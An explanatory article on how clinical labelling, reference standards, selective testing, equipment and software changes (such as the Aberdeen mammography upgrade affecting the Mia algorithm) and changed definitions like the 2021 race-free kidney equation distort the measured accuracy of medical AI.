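Clinicians supply most of the answers that developers use to train and test an algorithm. They help choose what it should predict, write the labelling rules, label the cases, settle disagreements and pick the cases for the final test. Mistakes at these stages are hard to notice later, because a model trained and tested on labels with the same flaw can score well and still be wrong about patients.

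### Choosing what to predict

The best-known example of a poor target is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, which insurance claims record in detail. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

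The researchers compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital with the patients' health records. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But it underestimated Black patients' needs because their medical costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because Black patients had more difficulty getting care.

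A standard accuracy test would have missed the problem because it would have treated cost as the right answer. To measure how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. A hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients needed a target other than total cost. Cost still had some justification, since the programmes were partly meant to save money and the model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients.

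Doctors' review did little to correct the error. Primary care doctors considered enrolling patients in the programme if they scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* tells developers to ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Clinicians can help answer this because they know how the records are created. For any proposed target, they can ask who might be ill without the data showing it. For example, if the target is cost, the data can miss illness in people who struggle to get to a clinic.

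### Writing the rules and settling disagreements

Once developers have a target, clinicians have to define a positive case and apply the definition consistently. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied this problem in diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade on a five-point scale. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then settled their disagreements by adjudication, discussing each disputed photograph until they reached a consensus.

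The individual specialists had found only 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus identified as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three found 88%, missing 25 of 210 cases. These figures are probably too high, because the same specialists helped set the consensus. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in setting it found 75% to 76% individually and 84% by majority vote.

The ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. In 69, they had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 involved marks such as dust on the lens, and 30 involved confusion between a microaneurysm and a small haemorrhage, a distinction that can decide whether disease is graded mild or moderate. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most graders make, but in a discussion one grader can point to the spot that the others overlooked.

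Discussion also revealed that specialists were applying different rules for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Graders judged it by looking for fatty deposits nearby. The protocol counted only deposits within one disc diameter (the width of the optic nerve head) of the centre, while some specialists counted those within two. The specialists settled on one disc diameter for the final test set, but the photographs used to tune the model had labels based on two, so the same eye could have been positive in the tuning set and negative in the test set.

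Adjudication takes too much specialist time to use on every case. Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 of the photographs they used for development, or 0.22%, and relied on ordinary grades for the other 1.6 million. They used the adjudicated photographs to choose settings such as image resolution. The final model had an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model. The team also used more training photographs, sharper images and a newer type of model, so adjudication may not have caused the improvement.

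The evidence is clearer that adjudication made improvements easier to measure. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but made little difference when measured against the majority vote. Sharper images can help because a microaneurysm may fill only a single pixel at the lower resolution. Developers who tested only against the vote might have decided that sharper images were not worth the extra computing.

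Some panels save time by discussing fewer cases. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of rheumatic heart disease, at least two members of a seven-member panel read each heart ultrasound, and a third reader settled disagreements. However, if the first two readers make the same mistake, the scan isn't reviewed again. Krause's panel had the same weakness, though three graders are less likely than two to agree on a wrong answer.

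Algorithms can also do some of the labelling. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlined the layers of the retina but worked poorly on scans from other devices. The researchers used the old model to label the new scans, then trained a second model on those labels while deliberately distorting the images. The second model's outlines were accurate in the example shown. It is still unclear whether this method could make manual labelling unnecessary. The old model's mistakes also become labels, so clinicians should at least check a sample of them.

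### Tissue, experts and follow-up

The best reference standard depends on what the algorithm is for and what the developers can afford.

| Reference standard | Cost | Delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue or laboratory proof | High if it requires a biopsy or surgery, which also carries a risk for the patient | Usually days or weeks | The sample misses the disease or is inconclusive, and many patients never have the test |
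| Expert consensus | Several specialists' time for each case | Hours to weeks | Experts overlook the same signs, or the image does not show the disease |
| Follow-up over time | Low if a disease registry exists, high if staff must trace each patient | Months or years | Patients drop out, new disease appears after the original test, or treatment changes the outcome |

Expert consensus is limited by the image the experts look at. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI for finding inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the lesions confirmed by examining the tissue, while a three-dimensional scan showed 89%. Yet in 34 of the 44 AI studies reviewed, the labels came from people reading the same image the model was given, or the source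 was unclear.

The choice of standard may greatly affect the results. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when judged against two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another study, which used three-dimensional scans as the standard, products from the same family had a sensitivity of 47.9%. The standard may explain only part of this gap, because the first study had only 20 X-rays and the studies differed in other ways.

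Developers often combine reference standards. In Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues' *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021), a woman recalled after a mammogram counted as having breast cancer if a biopsy confirmed it or if she was diagnosed within 24 months of a negative assessment. The researchers excluded 102 examinations because information for the reference standard was missing. Five women were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, and four of these cancers had not been visible on the original mammogram. Those four mammograms should be labelled positive if the algorithm is meant to predict who will be diagnosed within two years, but not if it is meant to mark visible cancers.

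### What an imperfect standard does to measured accuracy

When the reference standard is wrong about some patients, a study can mark the algorithm down for being right. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for this effect. Let *P* be the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Let *Se* and *Sp* be sensitivity and specificity, with the subscript A for the algorithm and R for the reference standard. If the two make their errors independently:

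apparent sensitivity = [*P* × *Se*<sub>A</sub> × *Se*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*<sub>A</sub>) × (1 − *Sp*<sub>R</sub>)] / [*P* × *Se*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*<sub>R</sub>)]

The bottom line is the share of patients that the standard classifies as diseased. The top line is the share of patients that both the standard and the algorithm classify as diseased.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

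| | Standard positive | Standard negative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the disease | 90 | 10 |
| 900 patients without it | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 135 | 865 |

A perfect algorithm flags exactly the 100 patients with the disease. But the standard counts 135 patients as diseased, and the algorithm flags only 90 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 90/135, or 67%. Its specificity appears to be 855/865, or 99%.

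Most of the error comes from the 45 healthy people whom the standard calls diseased. If the standard's specificity were 99%, it would mislabel only nine healthy people, and the perfect algorithm's apparent sensitivity would be 91%. The problem is worse for rare diseases. With the original standard and a prevalence of 1%, the perfect algorithm would appear to find only 15% of cases.

A second algorithm that exactly copied the standard, including its mistakes, would have a true sensitivity of 90%. It would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, so a hospital that compared the two algorithms would buy the worse one.

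Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume that the algorithm and the standard make independent errors if they work by different mechanisms. The assumption might hold for an algorithm that reads scans and a standard based on a blood test, but it is doubtful when the algorithm and the experts look at the same image. In an invented example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a moderate correlation between test and standard results in people with the disease made a sensitivity of 80% look like 96%. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that if human readers see 27% of lesions on dental X-rays and a model reproduces their labels with a sensitivity of 90%, the model would find only about 26% of the lesions.

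Researchers can correct for independent errors if they know how accurate the standard is. In one of Sherwin's examples, a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and an apparent specificity of 80%. If the standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's true sensitivity is 91% and its true specificity is 86%. If the standard's figures are instead 75% and 90%, the test's are 85% and 100%. Correcting with a guess about the standard's accuracy may therefore not improve the estimates.

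### When only some patients get the definitive test

Doctors rarely give every patient the definitive test. Patients with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, while those with a clear scan usually go home. Counting only the patients with a definitive result biases a study, a problem Arifin and Yusof (2025) call partial verification bias in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*.

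Suppose an algorithm flags 80 of 100 patients with a disease and 90 of 900 without it. All 170 flagged patients have a biopsy, but only one in ten of the other 830 does. The biopsied group includes 82 patients with the disease, 80 of whom the algorithm flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is really 80%. The group also includes 171 patients without the disease, 81 of whom the algorithm cleared, so its specificity appears to be 47% when it is really 90%.

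If doctors chose the unflagged patients at random, researchers can correct the result by counting each of them ten times. Similarly, in the study of rheumatic heart disease, every child who screened positive and a random sample of those who screened negative had a confirmatory ultrasound, and the researchers estimated the missing diagnoses statistically. Such corrections usually assume that the recorded data explain who was tested. They can fail if doctors order biopsies because of a suspicion they never write down.

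Selection is a particular problem when it depends on the method being tested. *Diagnostic efficacy of fecal markers combined with alarm symptoms*, a commentary on a study of children with abdominal pain, points out that only 69 of 347 children had an endoscopy. Doctors had selected them using alarm symptoms and a stool marker, both part of the diagnostic strategy that performed best. Some of the other children may have had a disease that nobody looked for.

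The same problem affects studies of medical AI. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only 7 of 13 studies checked women with negative screens against a cancer registry. Without some form of follow-up, a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed counts as a correct negative. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* found that partial verification was the most frequent source of bias in studies of thyroid nodules, because tissue results were generally available only for nodules that surgeons had removed. This left out patients whose doctors were only monitoring a nodule, although an algorithm would have to assess them too. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests that a combined standard that includes blinded expert review and long-term follow-up could bring more of these patients into studies.

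Selective testing also distorts training when developers label untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines what happens when doctors test some groups less often than others. If 10% of each of two groups has a disease, but doctors test 80% of the sick people in one group and 40% in the other, developers would label 8% of the first group and 4% of the second as sick. A model could then learn that the second group has half the risk. Developers can avoid assuming that untested patients are healthy by training only on tested patients, but the model may then be unreliable for untested ones.

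### Labels from AI-assisted reports

Radiology reports are a convenient source of labels because hospitals already have large numbers of them. But if a radiologist accepts an AI draft that misses a lung nodule, the scan will be labeled as having no nodule. If the algorithm is later tested against that label, its mistake will count as a correct answer.

The Nottingham experiment suggests how large this effect could be. Readers found 71% of the software's missed cancers unaided, but only 39% when they saw its output. Suppose an algorithm finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the radiologists report all 80. Working alone, they would add about 14 of the other 20, so the algorithm's sensitivity measured against their reports would be 80/94, or 85%. If they saw its output, they would add only about 8, and its sensitivity would appear to be 91%, because their reports would leave out more of the cancers it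 missed.

Repeated training on AI-generated reports could make models worse. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained each new generation only on the previous generation's reports. Every generation used the same real X-rays. Over four generations, the share of reports that said "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. In related experiments, adding real data reduced the decline, but adding more AI-generated data did not prevent it.

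This was an extreme test, because no radiologist corrected the reports and later generations of the model were trained without human-written ones. Some results are also hard to reconcile, since the final model reportedly detected only 30% of collapsed lungs but flagged one in 95% of all images. The experiment is a reason to keep AI-written reports separate from human ones, but it doesn't show how fast a hospital's models would deteriorate.

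Developers can avoid the problem by using biopsy results or follow-up as labels, or by asking experts to read the images again without seeing the AI's output. The second remedy stops the algorithm from influencing the experts, but Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that the experts and the algorithm may both still miss a lesion that the image does not show.

### Test cases and records

Clinicians who choose the final test cases can raise or lower the measured accuracy without changing the algorithm. Ong and colleagues warn that leaving out blurred or borderline images inflates measured performance. In one dental study that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, sensitivity was 33.6% for lesions smaller than a millimetre and at least 80% for those of 1 to 5 millimetres. Assuming 80% for the larger lesions, overall sensitivity would be about 57% if half the lesions in the test were smaller than a millimetre,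 and 75% if a tenth were. The test set should therefore resemble the patients the algorithm will be used on, and the results should be broken down by the features that make a case hard.

Cases may need new labels later, for example because an official definition has changed, and good records can make relabelling easier. If graders record how far the nearest fatty deposit is from the centre of the retina, software can work out the label for macular oedema under either of the disputed limits, one or two disc diameters. If they record only "positive" or "negative", someone has to look at the photographs again.

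| What to record | How it helps later |
|---|---|
| The original image or test result, with the device and software version | Graders can look again, and developers can separate cases by equipment. |
| The findings and measurements behind the label | Software can apply a new cut-off without regrading. |
| The labelling rules in force and the date | Developers can find labels that follow an old rule. |
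| Each grader's first answer as well as the final one | Researchers can measure disagreement and identify doubtful cases. |
| Which definitive test the patient had and why, and how long follow-up lasted | Researchers can correct for selective testing. |
| Whether the clinician saw an algorithm's output, what it was and which version produced it | Developers can exclude labels that the algorithm may have influenced. |
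| Any treatment that the output prompted | Researchers can tell when treatment may have changed the outcome. |

Published studies often lack basic information of this kind. Ong and colleagues cite a review of approved AI tools for eye images, in which only 52% of the clinical studies reported patients' ages and 21% reported their ethnicity. Of the 44 dental studies, 17 reported how closely the people who labelled the images agreed.

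## When new scanners, software or test kits change the data

An algorithm's measured accuracy applies to the equipment that produced the test cases. Hospitals replace scanners every few years and update their software more often. Acquisition shift is a change in the algorithm's input data caused by a change in measurement, such as a new scanner, software version or test kit, while the patients and their diseases stay the same.

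*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives a toy example of a model that estimates a tumour's volume from a CT scan. The image depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up more clearly. If a hospital later increased the dose, the model would estimate larger volumes for tumours that had not grown.

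If a new machine raises everyone's score, a screening programme will recall many more women and find few extra cancers. If scores rise because the programme has started inviting older women, some of the extra high scores will be correct, since more of these women will have cancer.

### How scores can move without anyone noticing

A mammography machine processes each image before a radiologist sees it. RAD Magazine's *Testing the quality of image processing for human and AI readers* distinguishes pre-processing, which corrects for flaws in the detector and the X-ray beam, from post-processing, which adjusts the image to suit the reader. A new version of the post-processing software might sharpen edges or increase contrast. A radiologist would still recognise the same mass, but an algorithm calculates its score from the pixel values, so a slight change to millions of pixels can change the score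 of every examination.

The radiation dose may also drift without staff readily noticing. Digital systems can display images from a wide range of exposures with a similar greyscale, according to *Commissioning and Routine Testing of Full Field Digital Mammography Systems* (2025), the NHS testing protocol for breast screening equipment. Settings also differ between machines of the same model. Medical physicists who collected data from 497 mammography systems in the UK found two to seven versions of the acquisition software in use on each of the seven models.

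A CT scanner computes an image from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. The same measurements can produce a smooth image or a sharp, grainy one, depending on the reconstruction setting. Software that outlines a lung nodule may put the nodule's edge in a different place on each image.

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue, and the thickness of the slice, the batch of dye and the scanner all affect the colours. Many pathology algorithms use a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that converts an image into a list of numbers, which a smaller model then uses for a specific task. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could use these numbers to identify which of five scanners had produced an image, with an accuracy of 98.6% to 100% depending on the foundation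 model. A model trained on such numbers can easily learn differences between scanners along with differences between tumours.

Even a scan's file format can affect software's output. Ong and colleagues exported one retinal scan in three ways and ran the same software on each file. It outlined the retina correctly on one, left a gap in the outline on another, and failed to trace a faint membrane on the third. They also report that upgrading a hospital image-management system changed the resolution of exported scans and the outlines that software drew.

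### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Suppose an algorithm's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, within each of two groups, with a mean of 0 for healthy women, a mean of 2.5 for women with cancer, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the healthy women. The table shows the results of using this threshold for 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, with the original scores and with every score moved up or down by 0.7.

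| Scores | AUC | Healthy women flagged | False alarms | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 5% | 497 | 48 | 12 |
| 0.7 higher | 0.96 | 17% | 1,713 | 56 | 4 |
| 0.7 lower | 0.96 | 1% | 95 | 34 | 26 |

The AUC does not change, because the women stay in the same order. A rise in scores soon becomes obvious because the clinic fills with healthy women. A fall in scores is more dangerous, because the department sees fewer false alarms, which it may welcome, and the 14 extra missed cancers are found only when women develop symptoms or return for the next round.

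The AUC is a poor warning even when only some machines change. If scores were 0.7 too high for only half the women in the example, the AUC for the whole group would still be 0.95.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found this pattern in real mammograms. They set a cancer-detection model's threshold on images from Hologic machines so that sensitivity equalled specificity, then applied the model to images from three other manufacturers. It still ranked the images well by likelihood of cancer, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. On images from IMS Giotto machines, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.295. When the researchers rescaled the scores to match the Hologic distribution, the index rose to 0.651, because the threshold had been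 wrong for the original Giotto scores.

On Siemens and GE images, Youden's index was about 0.6 both before and after the rescaling, even though the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted there too. A hospital that monitored only the index would have missed the change, because a gain in sensitivity can cancel out a loss of specificity. The Giotto images came from Hungary and the Hologic ones from the UK, so differences between the women may partly explain that result. However, in a separate simulation on a single type of scanner, sharpening the images, as a software update might, was enough to shift the balance.

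### The software upgrade in Aberdeen

The clearest documented case comes from breast screening in the Aberdeen area. In 2023, de Vries and colleagues, who later ran GEMINI, reported a test of Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies. They ran Mia on 55,916 past examinations from April 2016 to March 2019, so its output affected no patients. Mia's AUC was 0.95.

Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, which made Aberdeen's machines, but nobody had evaluated it on this Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions. On a test set of 45,444 examinations, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women at its preset threshold of 0.1117, while the first human reader recalled 5.4%. Mia flagged 298 of the 303 cancers found at screening, along with 21,631 other women.

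The researchers gave Kheiron a separate sample of examinations, from which the company calculated a threshold of 0.2938 for the site. When they plotted Mia's recall rate month by month at this threshold, it jumped on four of the five machines, at different times, although Mia itself had not changed. They checked the image headers, which store details such as the machine and its software version with each image, and found that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the mammography software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

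| | Mammography software 1.7 | Mammography software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Threshold later chosen for Mia | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The different upgrade dates are strong evidence that the new software caused the jumps, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The first reader's results stayed broadly stable, so the radiologists would not have noticed the problem from their own work.

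An average over the whole period would have partly hidden it too. Only about 18% of the examinations took place after the upgrade, and the site threshold of 0.2938 was much closer to the value that suited the old software than to the one that suited the new.

With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia had a recall rate of 13.0% on the test set, a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 87.6%. Compared with the preset threshold, it flagged 21 fewer cancers and about 16,000 fewer women without a cancer found at screening, or roughly 760 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed. It would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, but it also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers.

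The study covered one product at one centre, with mostly White patients, and the pandemic had delayed the collection of data on interval cancers. Only 66 of the 450 cancers found at screening came after the upgrade. The researchers had to send Kheiron another 35 cases from one machine to make the new threshold more stable, and they could not tell which of the changes in version 1.8 had changed the scores. Kheiron employees were among the authors, although academic researchers evaluated the results in a secure system that the company could not access.

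The case is also old, and newer products may be less affected by such an upgrade. A different upgrade might have raised Mia's scores less, or lowered them. The case shows that a routine upgrade can triple an algorithm's recall rate, but not how often this happens.

### A new blood test kit at Clalit

Acquisition shift also affects models that use laboratory results. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider. Clalit uses a model to estimate chronically ill patients' risk of hospital admission within a year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk more often. One of the model's 48 inputs is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood.

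Clalit trained the model on data from January 2018 to January 2019. In March 2023, it switched to a new LDH kit across the organisation. By mid-2023, a system monitoring the model's inputs had detected a change in the distribution of LDH values, and an investigation traced it to the kit. The distribution kept shifting for the next 18 months, presumably because each patient's old result stayed in the record until the next blood test.

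Doctors can easily overlook such a change. If a new kit gives higher readings, the laboratory can raise the upper limit of its normal range to match, and its reports will still mark the same patients as normal. A model that receives only the number cannot make that adjustment.

The effect on the risk scores was small. Clalit reran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected scores were off by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 point for about 1%.

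Noori and colleagues' claim that even small drifts could lead to clinically meaningful errors seems too strong for this case. They do not report how many patients would have moved up or down the nurses' list, and an error of this size matters mainly to patients close to a cut-off. The nurses also followed patients up at intervals of six months to two years, so few patients would have needed an urgent response to their score. A new kit for a more influential input could do more harm. The case is good evidence that checking a model's inputs can reveal a change within months, without waiting for patients' outcomes.

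### The same slides on five scanners

The Aberdeen study compared different women before and after the upgrade. Pathology allows a cleaner comparison because a laboratory can put the same glass slide through several scanners. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) put each of 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital through five scanners from three manufacturers, producing 1,920 images.

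The researchers tested 14 image models, 13 of them pathology foundation models. They trained smaller models on top of each, using a separate American collection, to predict features such as the tumour's grade and hormone receptors. The AUC was largely similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities depended on the scanner. A laboratory's threshold could therefore stop working after it replaced its scanner. None of the 14 models was reliably robust, and neither size, age nor amount of training data reliably predicted a model's robustness.

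Henriksen and colleagues measured how often such differences would change a patient's classification. They predicted the outcome of bowel cancer for 2,875 patients, each of whom had one slide scanned in the UK and another scanned on five machines in Norway. With ordinary training, two images from the same patient led to the same classification between about 75% and 91% of the time, depending on the foundation model. Some of the disagreement came from the slides rather than the scanners, because the British and Norwegian slides were separate slices of the tumour, 4 and 5 micrometres thick, and different laboratories had stained them.

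*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that a change of scanner reduced performance in 11 of 14 experiments. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and smallest for CT. One likely reason is that CT pixel values follow a physical scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, whereas the brightness of an ordinary MRI scan has no fixed unit.

Good results in one laboratory don't show which model will do best in another. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared the F1 scores of models that classify blood cells. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on images from the dataset used for training, but 34% to 72% lower on other datasets. The model that ranked first on the original dataset ranked tenth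 out of 15 on one of the others. The datasets may have differed in more than their equipment, so the scanner or microscope may not explain the whole drop.

### Harmonised images and more varied training data

Developers can try to prevent these failures by harmonising images, which means altering new images to resemble the ones the model learned from. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) describes a method for mammograms that ignores the black background and adjusts the breast tissue to match the brightness distribution of reference images. A model did better on two unfamiliar datasets with this method than with more complicated ones.

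Simple adjustments may also be safer. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) used a single tone curve, which changes brightness by the same rule across the whole image. When the researchers enlarged the network that chose the curve, results improved on the validation images but worsened on the test images. The training images did not include the least and most dense breasts, and the larger networks had adapted too closely to the types they had seen.

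Harmonisation can also remove differences that matter. A dense breast is brighter on a mammogram than a fatty one, so a method that makes both equally bright could hide a real feature of the patient. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question how to remove a device's effect on the data without obscuring disease.

Correction is also often incomplete. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) used pairs of scans to learn how five scanners changed the numbers a foundation model produces. Their method reduced the average difference between scanners by only 16.3% to 38.5%. These figures measure the distance between sets of numbers, not whether any diagnosis would improve.

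More varied training data is the other main form of prevention. Dockès and colleagues point out that collecting more cases from the same source does not correct a systematic bias. More images from one scanner do not show how another scanner would capture the same tissue. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) tested models that looked for dividing cells in breast tumours. Their average F1 score was 0.683 when the training images came from the same scanner as the test images, and 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner.

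Varied training data helps, but it has not solved the problem. Mia's training images came from four manufacturers' equipment, and its threshold still failed in Aberdeen. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 foundation models and found weaknesses in all of them. In the Stockholm experiment, the models with the most diverse training data seemed more robust, but they were not among the best at predicting tumour features.

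The most promising results come from training on paired scans. Henriksen and colleagues trained their models on images of the same tissue from different scanners and added a penalty whenever the predictions differed. Agreement between images of the same patient rose above 93% for six of the eight foundation models, and predictions of patients' outcomes were about as accurate as before or better. When they repeated the experiment for predicting the spread of early bowel cancer to the lymph nodes, one foundation model's agreement rose from 80% to 97% and its AUC from 0.63 to 0.73.

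The penalty needs careful tuning, because the researchers found that too heavy a penalty reduced accuracy. A model that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent but useless. Paired scans are harder to obtain in mammography than in pathology, because a second image would mean another dose of radiation. No training set can include a software version that does not exist yet, so a hospital still has to check each upgrade.

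### What to ask before an upgrade

The equipment supplier usually decides what an upgrade contains, and the algorithm's maker may not hear about it. The hospital department may be the only party that knows about both products. NHS Breast Screening Programme (NHSBSP) guidance already includes tests to perform after software changes to the imaging chain. But ordinary quality checks may not reveal a shift in an algorithm's scores. All the machines in the Aberdeen study met the programme's quality standards.

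Before it agrees to an upgrade, a department should ask:

1. **Which algorithms use data from this machine or test?** Laboratory staff who order a new kit may not know that a risk model in another department depends on the result.
2. **What will change in the data?** The answer should cover image processing, reconstruction, resolution, file format and units, as well as whether the algorithm receives raw or processed images.
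3. **Has the algorithm's manufacturer tested this exact model and software version, and at what threshold?** An assurance that Mia worked with Hologic images would not have been enough in Aberdeen.
4. **Can the upgrade start on one machine?** The others would provide a comparison, as long as similar patients use them.
5. **Who can suspend the algorithm, and how will staff work without it?** The department also needs to know whether it can return to the old software.

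The most useful question is whether the department can run the same cases through both the old and new systems. A laboratory can split a blood sample between two kits, and a pathologist can rescan a slide. If a breast unit has kept its raw images, the equipment supplier may be able to process them with both versions of the software, without exposing patients to more radiation.

Such a test can reveal a large shift with few cases. If an algorithm flags 30 of 300 recent mammograms processed with the old software and 90 of the same 300 processed with the new, the department has found a problem as large as Aberdeen's before it affects any patients, and without needing to know which women have cancer. The department should still add a set of known cancers, because a fall in scores is easiest to see in cases that ought to be well above the threshold.

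## When medicine changes its definitions

A definition change alters which answer is correct for the same patient and measurements, whereas a scanner upgrade alters only the measurements. Definitions change when an expert body moves a cut-off, creates new categories or replaces the formula behind a diagnosis. An algorithm trained on the old labels then keeps producing the old answers. Unlike labelling mistakes, those labels were correct when clinicians assigned them.

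Monitoring a model's inputs revealed the new blood test kit at Clalit, but it cannot reveal a change in definition alone. If the definition of kidney disease changes, for example, the retinal photographs that software checks for the disease look the same as before. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, note that tracking a model's performance over time can detect a shift in the labels, but only if clinicians keep labelling new cases.

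Definition changes usually come with a publication and a date, which gives hospitals one advantage. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how two American kidney organisations set up a task force in July 2020 to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. After ten months, the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (2024) that Stanford Health Care announced its switch on 12 November 2021 and made it on 1 December, which gave anyone running an algorithm there 19 days' notice.

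### The kidney equation that dropped race

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. If the estimate (eGFR), adjusted for body size, stays below 60 millilitres a minute for at least three months, the patient has chronic kidney disease.

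A widely used equation from 2009 raised the estimate by 16% for patients recorded as Black, because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. The 2021 version, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives in full, leaves out race and has different constants. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the two equations are:

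2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)<sup>−1.209</sup> × 0.993<sup>age</sup> (× 1.159 if recorded as Black)

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)<sup>−1.200</sup> × 0.9938<sup>age</sup>

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4, the 2009 equation gives 141 × 0.586 × 0.656, or about 54. If his record says he is Black, the equation multiplies this by 1.159, which gives 63. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.588 × 0.689, or about 58, whatever his race. The table also shows the results for a creatinine of 1.3.

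| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Recorded as Black | 2009 estimate | 2021 estimate | Position against the line of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Yes | 63 | 58 | Moves below it |
| 1.4 | No | 54 | 58 | Stays below it |
| 1.3 | Yes | 69 | 63 | Stays above it |
| 1.3 | No | 59 | 63 | Moves above it |

A Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 may therefore gain a diagnosis, and a man of another race with a creatinine of 1.3 may lose one, even though their kidneys have not changed. The new equation removes more diagnoses than it adds. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites an estimate that the equation lowered the number of people in the United States with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million.

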